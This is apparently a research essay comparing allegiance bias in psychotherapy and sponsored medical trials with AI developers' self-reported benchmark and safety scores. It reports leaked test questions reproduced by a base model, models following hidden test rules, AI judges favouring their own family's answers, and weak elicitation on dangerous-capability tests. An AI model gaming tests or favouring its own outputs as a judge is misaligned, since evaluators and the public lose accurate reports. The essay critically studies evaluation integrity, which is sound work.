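Differences in d are easier to compare across fields than ratios of d. Doubling an odds ratio always adds 0.38 to d, but the ratio between the two values of d depends on the starting point. If the odds ratio goes from 1.2 to 2.4, d rises almost fivefold, from 0.10 to 0.48. If it goes from 10 to 20, d rises only 1.3-fold, from 1.27 to 1.65. The conversion is approximate because the logistic assumption implies that the odds ratio is the same at every cut-off, but the gap for risk tools shrank when the cut-off moved.

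### Psychotherapy

Psychotherapy has a much larger set of trials. *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* (Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues, 2015) covers 240 trials from 30 meta-analyses in the library of Cochrane, an organisation that publishes reviews of medical evidence. The trials mostly compared a therapy with a waiting list, usual care or a similar control. A trial counted as allegiant if one of its authors had developed the therapy or had trained or supervised the therapists.

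Within each meta-analysis, the researchers divided the odds ratio from the allegiant trials by the odds ratio from the others. A result above 1 means that the therapy looked better in the allegiant trials. Because this method compares trials on the same topic, it does not confuse allegiance with differences between, say, treatments for depression and for chronic pain. Two raters judged each trial's allegiance without looking at its results, so the groups were not chosen based on which labs had found large effects.

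| Trials | Relative odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 meta-analyses | 1.31 | 1.03 to 1.66 |
| An author developed the therapy and also trained or supervised the therapists | 2.39 | 1.15 to 4.99 |
| An author had a weaker tie, such as supervision alone | 0.64 | 0.31 to 1.30 |
| Nobody checked how therapists delivered the therapy | 1.54 | 1.01 to 2.35 |
| Somebody checked how therapists delivered the therapy | 0.99 | 0.62 to 1.56 |

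Dragioti and colleagues describe the overall result as a 30% inflation of effect sizes, but the 30% applies to the odds ratio. That adds about 0.15 to d. Allegiance would make d 39% larger if the other trials had an odds ratio of 2, and 19% larger if they had an odds ratio of 4.

The effect also varied widely around this average. Allegiant trials had larger effects in 18 of the 30 meta-analyses and smaller effects in the other 12. For cognitive behavioural therapy, the most studied therapy, the relative odds ratio was only 1.07. Dragioti and colleagues suggest that researchers in this area have learned to run better trials, citing an earlier review in which the allegiance effect in cognitive therapy was strongest in the older studies. The gap was also absent for well-established therapies (0.94) and large for treatments that did not meet that standard (2.51).

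### Bias or better delivery?

Some psychotherapy researchers think the allegiance effect reflects better treatment. A therapy's developers know it well, choose good therapists and supervise them closely, so their patients may really improve more. If so, adjusting for allegiance in a meta-analysis would remove a real benefit from the estimate.

The gap disappeared in trials that checked delivery, which Dragioti and colleagues treat as evidence against the delivery explanation. But that explanation predicts the same result. If outsiders sometimes deliver a therapy badly, checks should catch the problem, and outsiders' results should then match the developers'. The evidence that checked and unchecked trials differ is also mixed. A direct test of the difference between 1.54 and 0.99 gives a z of about 1.4, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. Dragioti and colleagues' meta-regression,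 which adjusted for other features of the trials, did find a significant difference (p = 0.042).

Other evidence counts somewhat against better delivery as the full explanation. Training and supervision should improve delivery whoever provides them, yet trials whose authors had only weaker ties of this kind showed no advantage. Good delivery also seems to have little effect on outcomes. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy* (Schünemann, Jansen and colleagues, 2025) cites a summary that puts the effect of competence on patients' outcomes at d = 0.14 and the effect of following the treatment manual at d = 0.04. By comparison, the relative odds ratio of 2.39 for closely involved developers corresponds to d = 0.48.

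Schünemann and colleagues examined 50 studies that compared humanistic therapy, which stresses empathy and the patient's own experience, with other therapies. Many of the studies' researchers favoured the other therapy. Schünemann and colleagues found that allegiance was a significant moderator for only two of five outcomes and concluded that there was no clear evidence that it mattered. They suggested that strict entry standards for the studies may have limited its influence.

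That conclusion depends heavily on the significance threshold. At follow-up, humanistic therapy's disadvantage on symptoms was 0.37 when researchers had an allegiance against it and 0.16 when they did not, a significant difference. At the end of treatment the figures were 0.32 and 0.13, a nearly identical gap that was not significant. All five estimates were in the direction that allegiance predicts. The outcomes come from overlapping studies, so the estimates aren't independent, but they are compatible with a modest effect of around 0.2.

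Schünemann and colleagues also found that researchers with an allegiance against humanistic therapy were more likely to test a version of it that did not qualify as a genuine treatment. Their preferred therapy could then get better results partly because the comparison treatment was weak. Both sides of the debate could cite this as support, since the difference between the treatments would be real but the researchers' choices would have caused it.

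### Industry sponsorship

Drug companies have a more obvious financial stake. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51).

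These are risk ratios, which compare how often studies favour the product, not how large its effect is. Cochrane could not pool the effect sizes because the 19 papers that covered them reported their data differently. You need the starting rate to convert a risk ratio to an odds ratio. A risk ratio of 1.27 would mean an odds ratio of about 1.4 if 20% of independent studies were favourable, and about 2.1 if 60% were.

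*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* compared highly cited trials funded only by industry with those that had both industry and other funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 industry-only trials (92%) and in 85 of 106 trials with mixed funding (80%). The odds ratio of 2.9 is close to the Mozart factor of three, but the risk ratio is only 1.15.

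Badly run trials do not seem to explain the sponsorship gap. Cochrane found no difference between sponsored and other studies on most standard checks for bias. Sponsored studies more often reported satisfactory blinding, though their conclusions agreed less often with their own results. Companies may be more likely to pay for a trial when earlier evidence suggests that the product works, so part of the gap could reflect real differences between products. For side effects, which are a closer parallel to AI safety results, Cochrane had only four papers, too few to narrow the risk ratio beyond a range of 0.64 to 2.93.

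The pattern isn't universal. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*, a plan for a review of surgical research, lists 11 earlier studies, five of which found an association between sponsorship and positive results. Only two of the 11 had searched for trials systematically, and neither found an association. Some of the six studies that found no association may have been too small to detect one, so the count does not rule out an association in surgery.

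### Replications by the original authors

Replications offer another comparison, because the original authors have a stake in confirming their finding. *Replication*, an article on research in medical education, describes a search of 100 leading education journals that found only 221 replications among 164,589 articles. Almost two-thirds of the replications succeeded, but the original authors conducted more than half of them. When no author had worked on both studies, the success rate was about 50%. These figures imply that the original authors succeeded roughly 80% of the time.

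The odds at 80% are four times the odds at 50%, a larger gap than any of the others above. This gap probably overstates the influence of allegiance on any single study, because authors can choose which of their findings to repeat and may not publish a failure to replicate their own work.

The original authors may also be better at running the experiment, as Rauscher argued about the Mozart effect. *No relationship between researcher impact and replication effect* (Protzko and Schooler, 2020) tested a version of this idea with 100 attempts to replicate five psychology findings. It found no relationship between replication success and a researcher's standing, measured by the h-index (the largest number h for which the researcher has h papers with at least h citations each). This is evidence against blaming failed replications on weak researchers. But a researcher with many citations may have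 no experience of the particular experiment, so the finding is weak evidence about the specialised skill Rauscher had in mind.

### The same data in different hands

For a cleaner test, Breznau and other colleagues gave the same survey data to 158 researchers in 71 teams and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Before starting, the researchers said whether they wanted immigration laws to be tougher or more relaxed. The teams produced 1,253 estimates, ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive. Differences in participants, delivery or access to data could not explain the variation.

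Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalysed the results and concluded that researchers' views had influenced them. The raw averages hardly differed: 0.014 for pro-immigration teams, −0.008 for moderate teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams. Adjusting for the teams' academic disciplines, skills, experience and size widened the gap between the pro- and anti-immigration teams to 0.085 (standard error 0.031). That is equivalent to moving from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of the adjusted estimates.

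In their analysis, five decisions about the statistical model accounted for about two-thirds of the gap. These included whether to measure immigration as the share of residents born abroad or as yearly arrivals, and which countries and survey years to use. No single decision mattered much. The experiment's original analysis had found no influence of researchers' views, but it had adjusted for such decisions. If researchers' views affect their results through these decisions, adjusting for the decisions removes the effect the analyst is looking for.

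Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) argue in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding* that this result depends on a coding error that in effect excluded 80 estimates from four teams, all of which contradicted the hypothesis. With those estimates restored, the effect is no longer significant. The blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* explains that the original coding had put each of these teams in its own disciplinary category. It also notes that the effect appears only after adjusting for discipline, and that Borjas and Breznau had not explained why differences between disciplines would otherwise mask it.

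In their reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau deny that there was a coding error and stand by their conclusions. They found an effect in 88% of the 883 alternative models they tried, using a lenient threshold of p < 0.10, while Auspurg and Brüderl found none in 81 of their 84. Both sides had the same data, so their disagreement also shows how much a result can depend on the analyst's choices.

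The evidence for ideological bias is weak because the raw gap is small and the result depends on one adjustment. Borjas and Breznau acknowledge that only nine teams were anti-immigration, and they call their evidence exploratory. The experiment does show that competent people can get very different answers from the same data, so a researcher's preferences could have a large effect on the result.

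### Why a factor of three does not carry over

Converting the results to differences in d makes some of them roughly comparable. However, d has a different meaning in each field. In studies of risk tools, it measures how well a tool separates two groups of people, and in studies of therapy, it measures how much a therapy helps patients.

| Comparison | Extra effect with a stake (difference in d) |
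|---|---|
| Risk tools, main analysis | 0.39 |
| Risk tools, only high risk counted as a warning | 0.19, not significant |
| Psychotherapy, all trials | 0.15 |
| Psychotherapy, developer also trained or supervised | 0.48 |
| Psychotherapy, delivery checked | about 0 |
| Humanistic therapy, symptoms | 0.18 to 0.21 |

The rough estimates for the Mozart labs, 0.79 against 0.26, differ by 0.53, which is slightly above every figure in the table but not far from the one for psychotherapy developers who were closely involved in their own trials. The Mozart ratio looks exceptional mainly because the effect in other labs was so small. An extra 0.5 would triple an effect of 0.25 but increase an effect of 1.0 by only half.

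The gap tends to be largest when one person invents the treatment and also controls how others carry it out. It is smaller or absent for established treatments and in trials that check how the treatment is delivered. A factor estimated from two music laboratories therefore can't be used to correct AI companies' results, because their tests differ in all these respects. Tripling a score is also impossible on many AI benchmarks, since a model that scores 40% in an independent test can't score 120% in its developer's. Tripling the odds is possible, but it would raise a score of 40% to 67% and a score of 95% only to about 98%.

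## How could a developer's stake change the results it reports about its own model?

A developer can influence a result at almost every stage, from training the model to deciding which scores to publish. Some of these influences would make the developer's score differ from the one an outsider gets on the same test. Others, such as training on the test questions, would inflate both scores equally, so comparing them would not reveal the inflation.

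### Measuring the gap

System cards report benchmark scores, rates of harmful behaviour, and findings that a model lacks some dangerous capability, which usually means that it scored below a threshold on a test. They rarely report an effect size like Cohen's d, but nearly all of these results rest on proportions, so log odds can put them on one scale.

Let p_D be the developer's proportion and p_O the outsider's, for the same model on the same test. The developer-independent gap is then

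gap = s × [ln(p_D / (1 − p_D)) − ln(p_O / (1 − p_O))]

where s is +1 if a high score favours the developer and −1 if a low score does. A positive gap always means that the developer's result is the more favourable one. Here are three invented examples:

| Test | Developer's result | Outsider's result | s | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming problems solved | 70% | 62% | +1 | +0.36 |
| Weapons questions answered correctly | 20% | 30% | −1 | +0.54 |
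| Replies that deceive the user | 4% | 2% | −1 | −0.71 |

In the last row the developer reports more deception than the outsider does, so the gap is negative.

The formula fails when a developer finds no harmful replies, because the log odds of zero are infinite. The usual remedy is to add half a case to each count. If the developer finds 0 deceptive replies in 50 and the outsider finds 3 in 50, the gap is then about 2.0. Chance could easily produce a gap that large, because its standard error is about 1.5. If a developer publishes only a conclusion, such as "below the threshold", an outsider can't calculate a gap and can only check whether it would have reached the same conclusion.

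### Which direction favours the developer?

A developer usually benefits from a high score on a coding benchmark and a low score on a weapons test. Truong, Wang and colleagues write in *Strategic Evaluation* that a high leaderboard ranking brings market position, investment and attention from regulators. A low weapons score can spare the company the cost of extra safeguards.

A developer could benefit from either a high or a low score on some tests. A high score on a hacking test might attract customers who want to find flaws in their own software, but it might also make the model look too dangerous to release. An alarming result can support a developer's case for regulation or its reputation for candour. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) cites research that describes large technology companies as "problem brokers", which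 draw attention to certain problems and then offer technical solutions.

On some tests, a developer could benefit from either a high or a low score, which makes it easy to explain any result as bias after the fact. Suppose a developer reports a 12% rate of deception and an outsider finds 8%. The gap in log-odds is −0.45 if a low rate favours the developer, and +0.45 if the developer benefits from alarm. Anyone studying these gaps should therefore decide which direction favours the developer on each test before seeing the scores, and analyse the ambiguous tests separately.

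### Choosing which tests to publish

By 2024, researchers had described most of the ways a result can become biased. That year, *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning*, by Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, listed 44 practices that can make results misleading or impossible to check. They thought 26 of these could plausibly happen by accident, so finding one of those 26 wouldn't show an intention to deceive. They did not estimate how common the practices are.

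One of the simplest ways for a developer to skew its results is to run many tests and publish the flattering ones. Baack and colleagues collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of these, 38.5% appeared in the announcement of only one model and 63.2% in only one developer's announcements, so readers can't use most of them to compare developers. The study left out system cards, though, which may include less flattering results.

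Selective reporting can make a model appear better than an equally good rival. Suppose two models are equally good on 20 benchmarks, and the measured differences vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the developer of one publishes only the ten most favourable comparisons, its model will appear about 1.5 points ahead on average, even though every published score is genuine.

Developers may also leave a test out for innocent reasons. It may cost too much to run, or it may no longer distinguish the strongest models. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no scores for MMLU or MATH-500, two older benchmarks on which the strongest models now score close to the maximum.

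If a developer publishes results selectively, its model should do worse, relative to its rivals, when outsiders run the tests that the developer left out. Tests would also tend to disappear from the developer's reports after a disappointing score. Selective publication would not create a gap between the developer's results and outsiders' results on the tests it does publish. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) checked something similar by estimating models' capabilities twice, once from benchmarks that developers had optimised for and once from other benchmarks. It found no statistically significant evidence of optimisation or strategic reporting, but it used only 9 benchmarks of one kind and 10 of the other, so it could have missed a modest effect.

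### Training on the test

Contamination occurs when test questions or answers get into a model's training data. Developers can also train a model on questions that closely resemble those on the test. Truong and colleagues point out that a developer who knows which tasks a benchmark covers has a reason to concentrate on them at the expense of everything else.

Neither practice necessarily creates a gap between the developer's score and an independent one, because an outsider who gives the same model the same questions will get the same inflated score. The inflation shows up when the score falls on new or altered questions.

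*Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, a study from November 2026, found more direct traces in several recent Chinese models. The researchers gave each of four base models (models not yet trained to act as assistants) a few solved examples and one question from a benchmark, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often went on to produce other questions from the same benchmark with their official answers, none of which were in its input. It even reproduced a typo, "examble". Over many such runs, it produced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and 85% of the questions in OpenBookQA, a science test. A DeepSeek base model produced 9% and 0%, respectively.

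To measure the effect, the researchers counted every leaked question as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which took it from first to last among the four models, while the DeepSeek model lost only 1.5 points. This adjustment penalizes ERNIE too much, since it could presumably have solved some of the leaked problems anyway. Its HumanEval score, for example, drops from 100 to under 4. But the method also misses leaked questions that a model has paraphrased. The evidence that test questions leaked is therefore much stronger than the evidence of how well ERNIE would perform without them.

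The evidence about finished models is less direct. Terminal-Bench sets agents computer tasks and checks their work with hidden tests. An earlier audit by Schaeffer and Räuker found rules from the hidden tests in 23.3% of Kimi K3.1's attempts and in none of its predecessor's. When the auditors changed a task to contradict one of these rules, the model kept following the old rule. The November study found a similar difference between Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose output included apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, and Kimi K3, whose output did on 1.

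A model might guess some of these rules. When a task asked for a harmony in the style of Bach, Kimi K3.1 Pro listed the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checked, but these could be standard knowledge about choirs. Guessing is a weaker explanation for why the model keeps following a rule that the task now contradicts.

The same study gave two models 89 familiar programming tasks and then altered versions of them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%. The altered tasks may be harder. Testing a model that could not have seen the originals would help check this, because its score should fall only if the changes made the tasks harder.

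Contamination often happens by accident, because developers train models on huge collections of text from the internet. A stake could still matter, since a developer has little to gain from searching hard for a leak that raises its score. Developers may also have privileged access to a test. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) recounts that OpenAI funded the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath under an agreement to keep the partnership secret until OpenAI released its o3 model. OpenAI's promise not to train on the benchmark was only verbal. This arrangement created an opportunity for contamination, but it isn't evidence that any occurred.

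### Picking the best run

A model can get different scores on the same test because its answers vary. Leech and colleagues report that on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the highest and lowest of ten runs can differ by as much as 10%. A developer who runs a test several times and reports only the best run will overstate the model's average:

expected best score = average score + c × standard deviation between runs

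A developer may run a test several times and report only the best score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of two runs is on average about 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of five about 1.16 and the best of ten about 1.54. With a standard deviation of 1 point, reporting the best of ten runs therefore overstates the model's score by about 1.5 points on average. An outsider who reruns the test will usually get a lower score.

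Choosing among checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training, is harder to detect. If the developer releases the checkpoint with the highest test score, that score may be high partly because the checkpoint happens to suit those particular questions. An outsider who uses the same questions will reproduce this lucky advantage, and only new questions will remove it.

The same problem arises when a developer tries many prompts on a benchmark and reports only the best score. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can overstate how well the chosen prompt will work on new questions. The paper's remedy is to choose the prompt using some questions and score it on others.

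Selection inflates scores even when nobody has a stake in the result. In *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues estimated the inflation from picking the top entry on a leaderboard. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, two of 173 entries shared first place with 79.2%, and luck accounted for an estimated 0.9 points of that. The top score there rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation at the top ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. These estimates are for selection among competing entries. A developer that selects among its own runs could inflate its score by more or less, depending on how many runs it tried and how much their scores varied.

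### Tuning and elicitation

A developer can also make its model look better by testing rival models badly. Its own score may then be correct and match an independent result, even though its lead is exaggerated. To detect this, an auditor can check whether the rival's score is lower in the developer's table than in an independent one.

*The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on models with downloadable weights. Only eight of the teams had rerun the competing models in a single setup, and 22 had copied some or all of the comparison scores from elsewhere. Copying makes comparisons unreliable, but it isn't necessarily unfair to the rival, whose own developer had an incentive to get a good score. A developer that reruns a rival's model has more control over the conditions, but also more opportunity to tune the model badly.

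Academic research suggests that weak comparisons are common. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites a review of 76 papers that claimed machine learning could solve a class of physics equations faster than standard methods. Of these, 60 understated how well the standard methods perform. AI companies have made uneven comparisons too. Leech and colleagues recount that when Google launched Gemini, it compared Gemini's score on school mathematics problems with GPT-4 Turbo's, but tested the models differently. Gemini answered each problem 32 times and its most common answer counted, while GPT-4 Turbo's score came from an ordinary prompt with five worked examples. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests, also says this kind of voting can inflate a score, although it found no significant inflation in the GPQA scores it checked.

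A developer has an interest in weak elicitation on tests of dangerous capabilities. An engineer who sees a surprisingly low coding score will probably look for a bug in the test harness. The same engineer might accept a low score on a weapons test because it is good news. Suppose bugs lower a model's score by 10 points on three in every ten tests. If the team finds all the bugs in its coding tests and none in its weapons tests, the weapons scores will be 3 points too low on average, even though nobody tried to lower them.

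Weak elicitation does occur. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Stein-Perlman reports that a Meta model scored 5% on a set of hacking tests, then 100% after other researchers improved the elicitation. On some AI research tasks, a model scored 0.21 for Anthropic after scoring 0.51 for METR, a nonprofit evaluator. Stein-Perlman says he cherry-picked his examples, and Anthropic had warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Lack of skill or effort could also explain both cases.

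A developer's own documents could help show whether its stake or a lack of skill explains why it failed to bring out a model's dangerous capabilities in testing. They may show which tools, how much computing power and how many attempts the model had on dangerous-capability tests and on ordinary benchmarks. If a team brings out its model's abilities well on coding tests but poorly on similar hacking tests, its stake becomes a more plausible explanation, unless there is a practical reason for the different settings.

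### Scoring rules and thresholds

The same answers can produce very different scores. If a model solves a task on a proportion p of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving the task at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 15% chance of succeeding on each independent attempt, it has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. According to Stein-Perlman, Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then got about 0.72 after recalculating it to allow for several attempts.

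Whether a scoring rule is lenient depends on the test. Counting only one attempt is strict for a coding benchmark but lenient for a hacking test, because a real attacker can keep trying. Stein-Perlman reports that OpenAI and Anthropic allowed only one attempt on their AI research tests, although Anthropic had earlier planned to allow ten. The harness can also affect scores. Leech and colleagues note that Llama 65B, a Meta model, scored about 30% lower on MMLU in one harness than in others because the prompts were formatted slightly differently.

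An outsider who has the model's saved answers can detect a lenient scoring rule by rescoring them under other rules. One unusual rule is weak evidence of bias, but it would be much harder to excuse a developer that repeatedly counts the best of several attempts when it wants a high score and a single attempt when it wants a low one.

Even when a score is correct, the developer can change how it interprets the score. In its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic said that it no longer considered its version of LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark, a valid way to rule out dangerous capabilities. Stein-Perlman points out that in its Claude 4 report, Anthropic described the model as below the threshold without repeating or acknowledging that earlier statement. Developers can have good reasons to revise a threshold, for example when a test turns out to predict real danger poorly. A sign of bias would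 be thresholds that mostly changed after the developer knew the score, and mostly in the direction that permits release. Dated copies of safety policies and system cards would show this pattern, but only for companies that publish their thresholds.

### Using the developer's own model as a judge

Many tests call for long answers that a program can't simply mark right or wrong, so developers and researchers often use another AI model as the judge. A judge from the same company as the model being tested might score that model's answers too high.

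In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI judges favor models from their own company, using a benchmark of whether AI agents act safely. A panel of three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, decided by majority vote whether each action was safe. For each of four models from these companies, the researchers took 250 answers and replaced the judge from that model's company with a DeepSeek model.

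| Model judged | Rated safe by the original panel | Rated safe with the judge replaced | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.8% | 76.4% | +0.4 (−1.0 to 1.8) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.4% | 74.4% | +2.0 (−1.1 to 4.8) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.0% | 79.6% | +0.4 (−0.9 to 1.8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.4% | 69.6% | +0.8 (−1.3 to 2.9) |

All four differences favour the company's own model, but every interval includes zero. The largest is only 0.11 in log odds. But majority voting limits one judge's influence, because its vote matters only when the other two disagree. If they disagreed on 15% of answers, a judge that wrongly approved a tenth of those would move the result by 1.5 percentage points. A developer that used its own model as the only judge could see a larger effect.

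Other studies have found clearer favouritism. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues had eight models answer 620 medical questions and then rank all eight anonymised answers to each question. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, by an average of 1.22 places. In simulated consultations with patients, the difference was 0.53 to 0.62 places.

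A good model may prefer its own answers simply because they are better, which makes these comparisons easy to get wrong. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of models judge one another's answers. When they compared how each judge treated its own family's answers with how it treated the others', Qwen looked strongly biased (0.160) and Yi looked unbiased (−0.004), but Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst. When they instead compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, Qwen and Yi showed the same favouritism (0.076). Across the four families, favouritism ranged from 0.034 to 0.084 (3.4 to 8.4 percentage points), and the overall effect was 0.27 to 0.30 in log odds, an odds ratio of about 1.3.

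The effect isn't universal. In *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, judges were modestly lenient towards models from their own family, but this barely changed how the models compared. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no favouritism after controlling for answer quality and question difficulty. *SemVerBench* (2026) looked for a related bias, in which models do better on test questions written by their own developer's models, and found no significant advantage. Gemini scored lower on its own questions (70.0%) than on those written by other companies' models (83.9%).

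The type of judgment may explain some of the disagreement. The judges in AURA-Eval had a written explanation of the risk and chose between "safe" and "unsafe". Preferences about style can influence judges more when they rank eight medical answers. Awuni and colleagues found that judges assigned higher probabilities to text from models in their own family, and that accounting for this reduced the favouritism by 61%.

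Models can also favour their own names. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) found that chatbots paired positive words with their own names far more often than with competitors' names. The preference vanished when the researchers used GPT-4o through its programming interface, where it apparently had no information about which model it was. When the researchers told a model that it was a competitor, the preference mostly switched to that competitor. This preference can't explain the medical results, though, because those judges were not told who had written the answers, and revealing the names slightly weakened their favouritism.

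An outsider could look for this effect in a developer's own results by having an independent judge score the saved answers again. If the original judge favored the developer's model, that model's score would fall more than its rivals' scores. This would count as allegiance bias only if the developer's stake had influenced its choice of judge or its willingness to check that choice. The developer might have used its own model as the judge merely because it was convenient and free.

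### How far does the comparison with the Mozart effect hold?

AI research has an advantage over research on the Mozart effect because two laboratories can test the same model with the same questions and settings. Steele and his colleagues could not test Rauscher's students again under the same conditions, so differences between the participants could always explain a failed replication.

Repeating a test exactly is difficult in practice. Shang and colleagues ran each of their judges three times with the setting that is meant to remove randomness, and the three verdicts matched on only 86.6% to 98.8% of items, depending on the judge and the type of question. Companies also update models without changing their names, so an outsider may get a different score because it has tested a different model. Leech and colleagues cite a dataset of 63 commercial AI services in which more than 60% changed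 substantially in performance over time.

A developer can also keep changing its model until it passes a test, and can decide which outsiders may test it. Rauscher could not spend months training her students in paper folding before the experiment, or choose which other psychologists tested them. The higher score is fair if the developer's changes fix the underlying problem, but if they remove only the failures that the test detects, the score is misleading and every outsider who uses the same test will reproduce it. A gap of zero between the developer's results and outsiders' results is therefore weaker evidence of an unbiased result than it would be in psychology, where each laboratory recruits its own participants.

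Control over access also lets the developer publish its results first. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) notes that independent checks of the most advanced models' scores arrive weeks to months after release. By then, customers, journalists and regulators may have acted on the developer's figures.

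## Are developers' capability scores higher than independent ones?

Developers' scores are usually higher than independent ones, but only slightly when both sides run the same test in much the same way. On the science test GPQA Diamond, the gap is about one percentage point. Some published gaps are 15 points or more. In the best-documented of these cases, the two sides used different tools or tested different versions of the model, and nobody has separated the effect of those differences from the effect of the developer's stake in the result.

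### Epoch AI's comparison

GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four possible answers. Epoch AI took the best-performing model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared its own score for that model with the one the developer published.

| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Epoch's standard error | Gap (points) | p |
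|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | +1.2 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | +1.7 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.2 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | +2.8 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | +0.5 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | +1.6 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | +0.4 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −2.7 | 0.32 |

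Epoch tested each gap separately by dividing it by the standard error of Epoch's own score. For GPT-5, z is (85.7 − 84.5) / 2.2, or 0.55, well below the 1.96 needed for statistical significance. No other model's gap came close to significance, and Epoch took this as a sign that systematic overestimation is rare.

The last row doesn't belong in a comparison of developers with outsiders. Mistral had published no GPQA result for this model, so Epoch used a score from another evaluator, which Mistral had endorsed. That score is also the only published one well below Epoch's. Without that row, six of the seven gaps favour the developer. If gaps were equally likely to go either way, at least six of seven would favour developers about 6% of the time.

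### Pooling the seven gaps

The usual way to combine the gaps is to weight each one by the inverse of its squared standard error:

pooled gap = Σ(gapᵢ / SEᵢ²) / Σ(1 / SEᵢ²)

standard error of the pooled gap = 1 / √Σ(1 / SEᵢ²)

For the seven models, the two sums in the first formula are 1.168 and 1.065. The pooled gap is therefore 1.1 points, with a standard error of 0.97 and a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 3.0. Including Mistral would have reduced the gap to 0.7 points.

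This calculation follows Epoch in treating the developers' scores as exact. If those scores are as noisy as Epoch's, the interval widens to between −1.6 and 3.8. The calculation also assumes that the errors for different models are independent. The result applies only to these seven models, not to everything their developers have released. Epoch's way of choosing models may have shrunk the gap a little, because a model is more likely to be picked as its developer's best if Epoch's score for it was too high by chance.

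Seven non-significant results are weak evidence that there is no gap. If every developer had overstated its score by 2 points, each test would have had only a 10% to 17% chance of detecting it, given Epoch's standard errors, and there would have been about a 40% chance that all seven missed it.

Those standard errors of 2 or 3 points are also a poor measure of the uncertainty in the gap, because they mainly reflect which questions happen to be in the test. Another 198 questions of the same kind would give a somewhat different score, but Epoch and the developers used the same questions, so this source of error affects both scores equally and cancels out of the gap. The variation between runs on identical questions remains, but it shrinks when a tester averages several runs.

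Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond. If single runs of a model vary with a standard deviation of 2 points and each developer published the result of one run, the interval for the average gap would be −0.4 to 2.7 points. If each developer instead published the average of four runs, the interval would be 0.3 to 2.0 points, and the gap would be statistically significant. Epoch's table doesn't list how many runs the developers used, so the seven scores could be consistent with chance or suggest a small real difference.

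Even so, the data rule out anything close to a tripling of the odds on this test. That would have raised Qwen 3 from 70.7% to 88%, and its developer reported 71.1%. Pooled across the seven models, the odds ratio is 1.07, with an interval of about 0.96 to 1.20. The top of that range is below the average of 1.31 for allegiant psychotherapy trials. However, developers have unusually strong reason not to inflate their scores on GPQA Diamond, because the questions are public and the test is cheap to run, so they could expect someone to notice.

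The choice of one model per developer also affects the comparison. Anthropic reported 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch's 16 runs averaged 55%, with a margin of 3 points. If the table had included that model, its gap would have been the only significant one. Epoch thought the two sides had used different settings but couldn't identify the difference, because testers often don't publish their prompts or their temperature, the setting that controls how much a model's answers vary.

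### A larger comparison

*Close, But How Close?* (2026), Sam Donahue's project at the AI safety research fellowship SPAR, found a larger average gap. Donahue compared 194 pairs of scores, each from a developer and an outsider who had run the same benchmark on the same model. The developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average (interval 3.51 to 6.55). For typical scores of 70% and 65%, that gap is an odds ratio of about 1.26.

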